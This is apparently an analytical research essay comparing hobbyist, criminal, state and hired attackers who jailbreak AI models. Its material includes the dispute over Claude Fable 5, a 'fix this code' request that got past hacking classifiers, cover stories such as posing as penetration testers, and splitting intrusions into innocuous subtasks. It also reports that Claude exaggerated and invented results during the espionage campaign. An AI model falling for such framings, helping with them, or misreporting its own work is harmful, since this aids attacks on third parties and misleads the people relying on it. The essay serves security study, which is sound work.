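Much of what people share is also trivial. Participants in the interview study challenged themselves to get instructions for raising the dead or a medical recommendation to eat human flesh. When Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks in the data that Shen and colleagues had released, they judged only 938 to be reusable for other requests. Another 1,036 were single-purpose role-play, often long stories meant to produce explicit content. Shen and colleagues used a broader definition, so their count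 of 1,405 jailbreak prompts isn't wrong, but a developer worried about weapons would care about far fewer of them.

Other biases make communities look less capable than they are. One group of jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked people not to post it publicly, where developers might notice. Popularity is also an unreliable guide to effectiveness. Of the 129 less popular prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, 16 worked more than 95% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5. A tester who picked ten such prompts at random would have had about a 73% chance of getting at least one of the 16.

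### Jailbreaks on newer models

These measurements are mostly of models from 2023 and 2024, which had much weaker safeguards than the leading models of 2026. The success rates therefore don't predict how often jailbreaks from a forum would work on a current model.

Public jailbreak communities still exist. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it. The paper describes jailbreaks as freely available and widely shared within these communities, but little studied outside them. The jailbreak it analyses gives the model a persona, as did the most widespread ones in 2023, so an old idea can stay in use for years even as individual versions stop working.

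But researchers can now get strong jailbreaks from other sources. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red teams and academic papers. Experienced red teamers developed most of them while attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher.

This may mean that public forums no longer produce the best attacks on well-defended subjects. Researchers may also find it easier to get tested jailbreaks from a bounty than to sift through thousands of posts. Some of the same people may also take part in both forums and bounties. A talented hobbyist who joins Anthropic's bounty has to keep the jailbreak secret, so it counts as a bounty finding and never appears on a forum.

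### Motive or numbers?

Motive explains why these people take part, since nobody would pay 803 people to spend a year posting mostly trivial jailbreaks. Motive also affects what they attack, as with the children's story website, though people who are playing tend to choose what is funny or shocking over what is dangerous.

It is less clear that motive makes each person more persistent. Most of the non-professionals Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. The UK AI Security Institute's salaried testers spent seven hours on a single jailbreak. Hobbyists had less need to persist in early 2023 because models were easier to break, but the community seems to keep going largely because new people take over when others lose interest. The 28 accounts that continued for months are the exception.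 Shen and colleagues tested prompts but didn't compare their authors, so we don't know whether these accounts found better jailbreaks or just more of them.

People without a hobbyist's motives can also write jailbreaks when asked. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study with 92 participants of varied expertise. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people with no special training jailbroke models, and those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. Knowledge seems to matter a lot, as it did for the hackers and testers Votipka interviewed.

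A developer could copy much of the rest by hiring more people for shorter periods, letting them see one another's attempts, and having them vote on what to develop further. Some professionals already use hobbyists' methods, so when they break a model, part of the credit belongs to people who were doing it for fun. One professional told Inie and colleagues that their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and done what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing.

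## What did each group of attackers find in Claude Fable 5?

Different groups of attackers have mostly worked on different models, so their results are hard to compare. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a partial exception. Bounty hunters, government testers, a well-known hobbyist, a bounty company and researchers at Amazon all attacked it within a few weeks, and Amazon's findings led the US government to restrict the model.

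### Three and a half days in public

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend important systems. It gave Fable 5 to everyone, but added classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

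Fable 5 launched on Tuesday, June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon began calling officials on Thursday night about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening they put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

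Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an improved classifier.

### The testers who went first

The invited testers had started before the launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

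Anthropic's launch announcement separately reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In Anthropic's open contest of 2025, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 were as hard to break as the system in that contest, 1,000 hours would turn up no universal jailbreak about 76% of the time. The tasks were different, so this estimate is rough, but the bounty alone can't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than the earlier system.

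The UK AI Security Institute came closer. Anthropic reports that the institute "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. This fits the institute's record of breaking other companies' models, but whether it would have succeeded with more time is unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the export controls shut the institute out as well.

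The institute may also have had better information than the bounty hunters. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores for earlier models. If it did the same for Fable 5, the institute's faster progress could come from better feedback as well as greater skill.

Two other tests in the announcement were narrower. An outside partner asked Fable 5, in single messages, for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could back up whenever a safeguard stopped it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier models, but most of the tasks were very simple.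 Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

### Pliny's screenshots

About two days after the launch, the hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

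Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers. Some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

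Anthropic's account is plausible, though it was judging its own product and no independent expert seems to have checked Pliny's examples. Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier is triggered, so an attacker who overlooks the notice could easily mistake its answer for one from Fable 5. The new classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, so getting an answer about it doesn't show that they failed. The system prompt matters even less, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

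Pliny may still have been right to call it a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word. A model's training to refuse requests is also a safeguard, so talking it out of a refusal is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous, which is a much stricter definition than most hobbyists use.

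### 0DIN's catalogue

0DIN pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, and it tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

Trying one catalogue on successive models is a sensible way to measure progress, and the fall is so large that Fable 5 was probably harder to break with known methods. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the subjects of the requests, the number of tries or the standard for success. Eleven working methods would be much more alarming if they produced instructions for attacking a power grid than if they produced rude poems.

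The suspension also cut 0DIN's testing short. Hall reasonably concludes that the true number is higher than 11, but less testing could also explain some of the drop from 91. And developers can train a new model against jailbreaks that people have already reported, so the model may resist those much better than new ones.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks and Hall's post advertises it. But a company that wanted to make Fable 5 look weak would probably not have highlighted a fall from 130 to 11. Hall's explanation of the export controls is less reliable. He blames Pliny's jailbreak, whereas Anthropic and Axios both trace the controls to Amazon's report.

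### "Fix this code"

Amazon doesn't seem to have published its report. The fullest outside account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security's founder, Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs. The researchers then turned these repairs by hand into scripts for testing them. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

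Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could learn where a program is weak by asking a model to fix its code, because the model has to find flaws before it can fix them. Kahn also notes that this technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without help.

Amazon's researchers are hard to classify as either assigned adversaries or motivated attackers. They presumably did the work for a salary, but Kahn reports that it is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a scandal could have hurt it. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

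The invited testers had spent far longer on Fable 5 but hadn't raised the same problem, perhaps because they didn't consider it one. A tester searching for a universal jailbreak could move on after seeing the model repair faulty code, because programmers buy the model to do that.

### How dangerous was it?

Anthropic gave the examples in Amazon's report to other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit.

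Anthropic therefore described the finding as a minor jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and argues that Amazon got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

Moussouris went further and argued that the safeguards hadn't failed at all, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work and that the controls mainly hurt defenders. But Moussouris acknowledges that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about how serious this jailbreak was, though it is good evidence that defenders valued Fable 5.

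The government considered the findings much more serious. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that White House officials had the National Security Agency help review them, and that the government believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

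Other concerns may have affected the decision. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to worries that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so outsiders can't check what officials relied on.

Anthropic and the officials were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic showed that the flaws in Amazon's report were ordinary. The officials seem to have worried about what else the same trick might make possible, which Amazon's examples can't show because the researchers had chosen flaws they already knew about.

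Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to test whether the disputed jailbreak adds anything to what weaker models can do. It would use real, unrepaired code containing a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the code using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, while others would try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did no better, that would show the jailbreak adds nothing. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

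The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the argument. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But only Anthropic and an expert it chose have described Amazon's report in detail.

The improved classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before.

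### A scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version, published by Anthropic in July, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by what it adds to existing tools, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to obtain. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the level the formula gives, but they can raise it if it seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and it counts only as "informational", however simple or well known it is.

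Under that rule, the scale's rating of "fix this code" would depend on whether the request unlocks anything that weaker models can't do, which Mowshowitz's experiment would measure. The request is short and has been in the news, so it would score highly for being easy to obtain and probably for being easy to use, although Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to make their scripts. It still gets level 0 if weaker models can do everything it unlocks, but if it can reach flaws that only Mythos finds, its simplicity makes it much more serious.

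The scale could also change which attackers seem to have done best. On a plain count, 0DIN has 11 working jailbreaks, Amazon has one, and the bounty hunters have no universal ones. If the 11 only produced material that is easy to get elsewhere, every group's published total of jailbreaks above level 0 could be nil. Or one of the 11 could be more serious than the other ten combined. Pliny's answers about hacking would also score zero if Anthropic is right that they contained only public information. (The scale doesn't cover the answers about chemistry or explosives.)

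Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for judging how much danger it adds. But a jailbreak then counts as less severe whenever a rival releases a capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. If every developer used this argument, each could excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to the others'. Anthropic also had an interest in giving the comparison so much weight, since it had been the company's main defence a few weeks earlier.

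### From July to Fable 5.2

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report hacking jailbreaks. On June 30 it had said that nobody had yet found a universal one. Pliny reportedly claimed to have a universal method in July, but no independent tester seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted it.

In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as before, but that the model will now allow some searching for vulnerabilities in source code. So part of what made Amazon's finding a jailbreak in June became a permitted use. Someone who counted each version's jailbreaks under that version's rules could find fewer in Fable 5.1 even if the model were no harder to manipulate.

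Franco (2026) avoids this problem in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* by testing three of Anthropic's models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An AI attacker tried each request in two ways. In the persuasion attack, it rewrote the request once as a persuasive appeal. In the search attack, it wrote several versions, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest based on the target's replies. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies found the answer harmful.

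| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both combined, hacking requests only | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These results help to reconcile Pliny's and Anthropic's accounts. Attacks on Fable 5 almost never worked for hacking, which its classifiers cover, but they worked 21.7% of the time for misinformation, which the classifiers don't cover. A skilled hobbyist could therefore have got many forbidden answers out of Fable 5 even if the classifiers worked as intended.

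Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 partly reflects the 44% of attacks to which it gave no reply, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the search attack worked about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A developer worried about misuse can reasonably count no reply as a success, but an attacker who finds a way to get a reply may be much closer to succeeding.

The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but not its size, and hasn't rerun the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision, but the search stopped after three, so it didn't test what an attacker would gain from weeks of persistence.

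Nobody seems to have published comparable results for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

### Whether the outsiders did better

The groups differed in what they counted as a result, and in who checked it.

| Attackers | What the published result counts | Who has vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | Universal jailbreaks | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
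| Pliny | Any forbidden answer | Pliny; Anthropic disputes it |
| 0DIN | Known jailbreaks that still work | 0DIN |
| Amazon's researchers | Flaws the model found after refusing to look for them | Anthropic and Moussouris confirm the behaviour but not the danger |
| Franco's AI attackers | Answers that AI judges found harmful | Five AI judges |

The outsiders reported successes within days, after thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But none of the successes they reported in June was a confirmed universal jailbreak, so they may not have found anything that the invited testers would have counted. The institute's salaried testers seem to have come closest to a universal jailbreak. That is mild evidence that assigned adversaries can find serious weaknesses, although the institute's skill and possible extra access could easily explain its progress.

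The outsiders had much more effect on what happened to the model. Anthropic initially played down both Pliny's finding and Amazon's, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could call the Treasury secretary. A contractor with the same report would probably have sent it to Anthropic, which might well have filed it as a minor problem. In this case, the influence of the person reporting a weakness seems to have mattered more than their motive or skill.

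As far as anyone knows, none of these attackers wanted to do harm. But a criminal who got past Fable 5's safeguards in June would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, and Anthropic's review of recent usage could have missed a careful one.

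## What do criminals and state hackers do with AI systems?

Criminals and state hackers usually want an AI model to help them attack someone else, so getting a forbidden answer is only a first step. Most of what the public knows about how they use AI comes from the companies whose models they used.

### Spies who posed as testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to steal confidential information from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

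To get past Claude's refusals, the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also wrote software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies had no information about what the jobs were for.

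These motivated attackers got help by pretending to be assigned adversaries. This works because testers and intruders make similar requests, a similarity that also made it hard to set the rules for Fable 5. Google describes a similar case. An attacker asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer they had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, and Gemini helped. The attacker kept using the same story for several weeks.

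The spies' cover story worked for many different tasks, so it was a fairly broad jailbreak for hacking, but they didn't need it to work on questions about nerve gas. A test that scores each request separately might have missed the problem altogether, because if a model scans a network at a contractor's request, most graders would record ordinary, permitted help.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could in principle supervise about 25 such intrusions at once. People who work this way need less persistence, because the software makes most of the repeated attempts.

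Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The group's high volume of activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, and banned accounts as it found them. The bans may not have set these attackers back much, because they had already broken into several organisations and seem to have passed some of that access to other teams. A ban would be a serious setback for an attacker who needed a model's help for months.

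### A business built on stolen keys

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote software to get around the safeguards on AI services, and others adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several price levels. The users made forbidden images, many of them nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

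The network got in with stolen API keys. An API key is a long password that a customer's software uses to identify itself, in this case to the Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the network's software sent requests under the real customers' names, tried to stop the service from rewriting those requests into safer ones, and showed users when a filter had rejected a request. Microsoft argues that this feedback helped the network work out how to get past the filters. It alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

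Users only had to fill in a simple form. A few skilled people had searched for ways past the safeguards and charged everyone else to use them, whereas hobbyists share theirs for free on jailbreak forums. A developer that estimates how long a novice would need to break its safeguards should also estimate how much a novice would have to pay someone who has already broken them.

Three of the seven users in the complaint don't seem to have made anything forbidden. Microsoft doesn't explain their motives, but they may just have wanted a cheap image generator.

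In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that customers' keys were being used to produce forbidden content, and found that they had been stolen. It sued in December, and the court let it seize a website that the network behind the abuse relied on. Members started blaming one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse the others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. All of this is Microsoft's side of the lawsuit. Its blog post describes the network collecting exposed keys from public sources, but in its complaint Microsoft admits that it doesn't know exactly how the network got them all.

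A red team hired to test the image model would probably have started with valid accounts and tried to fool the filters. It might have found the same gaps, but it would have had no reason to look for stolen keys. Storm-2139 combined jailbreaking with the use of stolen keys, an ordinary security problem that bug bounties usually handle separately.

### The cheapest attack that works

Security researchers were arguing about the gap between tests and real attacks before most people had heard of jailbreaks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that academics kept publishing powerful mathematical attacks on machine learning while real attackers used simple tricks. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would change a model's output. Someone who can calculate it can look for the smallest change that would make a fraud detector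 accept a fake bank website.

In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks of this kind and found none. A security company also gave them data on about 9,000 phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that its detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

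This sample could be missing the best attacks, because a page that completely fooled the detector would not have been among the uncertain cases. The team was cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, saying "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the team for the lack of any concrete evidence that intruders use gradients, but it doesn't report a new search.

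Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by cost, since an attacker picks the cheapest way to reach a goal and gives up if every way is too expensive. Researchers had mostly ignored cost. The team reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

In a 2021 phishing contest, teams had to get past a detector in as few tries as possible. The winners needed 320 tries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal in a hurry might well have preferred the third-placed team's method.

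The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose a fraudster wants 10,000 scam emails. They could spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak. They could also ask a guarded model for ordinary business emails and add the fraudulent part themselves, download an open model with weak safeguards, or buy stolen access. For two leading models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000. Spending that much would make sense only if one of those models would earn the fraudster at least that much more than the alternatives.

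The contractor's assignment was to break a particular model, so writing the emails with an unguarded one would have failed it. This difference comes from the task more than from motive. If the developer had asked for convincing scam emails by any available means, the contractor would presumably have used an unguarded model too.

Real attackers may also give up on a request sooner than a tester would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist who used Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. When Claude pointed out that the propagandist was scoring the station's staff partly on their politics, the propagandist gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The propagandist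 settled for a story with anonymous sources. A tester whose score depended on getting Claude to fulfill the original request would have had a reason to keep trying.

The argument from cost is much weaker when the attacker has no good substitute for a guarded model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon and can get it only from the most capable guarded models has a strong reason to look for a universal jailbreak. Tests for universal jailbreaks are therefore still worth running, but they are a poor guide to fraud and routine hacking.

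### Open models and familiar weaknesses

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described attackers who avoid the leading AI companies' safeguards, or at least avoid paying for access. Its November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, covers a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking software, originally designed for red teaming, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

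The NCSC found that the software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run. But none of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The software is also noisy, so defenders can detect it easily, although the agency warns that later versions may be quieter. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals.

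Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no separate safety classifier to get past and no account to lose. People who buy stolen access are still sending requests to a model with safeguards, so they may also need a cover story or a jailbreak.

Anthropic's 2026 report says stolen keys are popular because a thief can sell them or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and investigators will trace the activity to the owner first. One French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign, hiding among the owners' normal requests. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. Buyers of stolen access can become victims too. One group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but was really another model, and stole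 its customers' passwords at the same time.

Anthropic's conclusion is close to the NCSC's. Anthropic found that the attacks in its cases were of familiar kinds, but that AI had greatly reduced the labour they required. Both, however, describe AI-assisted attacks on ordinary computer systems. Getting past a model's safeguards is a separate skill, so their findings don't show that criminals lack new ways of doing it.

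### Some attackers do find new weaknesses

Some cases are exceptions to the claim that nothing is new. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates used an automated search to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Another of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

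Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers no longer used AI only to save time and had begun to use AI-enabled malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes AI helped to develop the exploit.

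These discoveries don't contradict Anthropic or the NCSC. A newly discovered flaw can still be of a well-known type, and the NCSC was describing the attacks it had seen since September. But a company told only that the attacks were "not novel" might wrongly conclude that fixing every published flaw would make it safe.

One case in Anthropic's report is unusually relevant to AI testing because the attacker targeted AI companies. This Russian-speaking extortionist had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. They used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated testing system to get the vendor's keys to several companies' models, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. They hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but the more than a dozen methods they tried all failed.

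The technique was familiar, but the target is interesting because a red team testing a model usually has no permission to attack the developer's suppliers, and might not think of them. This is a single case, but it is some evidence that motivated attackers look in places that testers don't.

State hackers may rarely make such attacks on the models' makers. In February, Google (2026) reported that it hadn't seen the most advanced hacking groups directly attack leading models or AI products, but had often seen private companies try to extract models, a form of corporate espionage.

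Anthropic argues that intent now separates state hackers from smaller groups more than sophistication does, and I think this is partly right. A hacktivist, a loose collection of extortionists and a Russian espionage group all used AI agents to attack many victims, and their motives showed mainly in what they took. The hacktivist built a site for looking up people linked to a political movement, the extortionists went for customer data they could threaten to publish, and the Russian group copied Ukrainian officials' messages and drone technology. But the Russian group also used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and tampered with hotel wifi to reach particular guests. This was considerably more elaborate than most of what the others did, so I think Anthropic overstates how much the differences in skill have shrunk.

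Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the same person was both a bounty hunter and a criminal, using the same skills against the same targets.

### Only some attackers get caught

All of these cases involve attackers whom somebody noticed. Suppose there are 100 attackers, 90 noisy and ten careful. If investigators catch half of the noisy ones and one in twenty of the careful ones, they will catch about 45 noisy attackers and perhaps one careful one, or none. Careful attackers would be 10% of the total but only about 1% of those caught. These reports are most likely to miss criminals who have an excellent private jailbreak and use it sparingly.

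Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but its threat reports describe only a few operations in detail. It says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. This should make published attacks look more inventive than the average attack. Careful attackers are harder to catch, which should have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

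The companies also have an interest in how these reports make them look. Describing spies as skilled makes the team that caught them look good, and Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign recommends Claude for defence. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. A company may also prefer not to publish a case in which its safeguards failed badly.

Anthropic's 2026 report found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models, and credits safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to help with it. The safeguards may have had that effect, but the report covers nine months, and the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of them. Attackers who were doing well with cheaper models also had little reason to switch.

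The NCSC's findings are a useful check on Anthropic's because the agency hears from organisations under attack, whichever model the attackers used, and doesn't sell a model itself. The two sets of findings agree, which makes it more likely that most AI-assisted hacking relies on known weaknesses. But like Anthropic, the agency can count only the attacks that someone detects, and it describes the current tools as easy to detect.

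Developers may also see less of the misuse as their safeguards improve. Anthropic can study only what people do with Claude, so it can't observe an attacker who gives up on Claude and runs an open model instead. If Anthropic reports fewer cases, fewer people may be committing crimes with AI, or more of them may be using models it can't monitor.

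## How could the two kinds of attacker be compared fairly?

The number of hours attackers spend is the easiest difference to separate from motive, because a short calculation shows how much it can explain by itself.

### What hours alone can explain

If a group of attackers finds universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of h per hour, its chance of finding at least one in t hours is 1 − exp(−ht), where exp(−ht) is the chance of finding none. Participants in Anthropic's open contest found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which gives an estimate of 1/3,700 for h. Attackers working at that rate would have about a 24% chance of finding one in 1,000 hours and a 56% chance in 3,000.

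So even a 3,000-hour bounty would produce no findings almost half the time if the bounty hunters were as effective per hour as the contestants.

One find also gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one find per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours, so the chance of success in 1,000 hours could be anywhere from 1% to 78%.

When attackers find nothing, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit on their average rate of finds. If they averaged three finds per 1,000 hours, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. A 1,000-hour test without a find therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above three per 1,000 hours, or about one per 333 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one find per 3,700 hours, testers would need about 11,100 hours without a find.

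These calculations depend on strong assumptions, mainly that both groups attack equally difficult systems, which wasn't true of Anthropic's bounty and contest. They also assume that the hours are independent, but a hundred people who each spend ten hours on the same published jailbreak haven't done 1,000 hours of independent searching. The rate may also rise as people learn a system, and all four of the contest's winners finished in its last two days.

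Research on ordinary software gives some support for a constant rate of discovery. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied how long secret flaws stayed secret, and a curve with a constant rate fitted their data reasonably well. But two other curves did too, and the discoveries were spread over years and many people, so the pattern for one team over a week could be quite different.

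The same arithmetic gives the size a real comparison would need. Suppose motivated attackers are twice as effective per hour as assigned ones, and both groups work for the same time. Researchers would need about 70 universal jailbreaks in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assigned group found them at the contest's rate, that would take about 84,000 hours per group, more than 20 times the length of the whole contest. Universal jailbreaks of well-defended models are too rare for such a comparison to be practical. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting lesser weaknesses or using a weaker model, but the result might not carry over to the hardest targets.

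### Estimating what both groups missed

Counting the weaknesses found doesn't show how many remain. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about a third of the fish in the lake. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used the method since work by Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as a catch.

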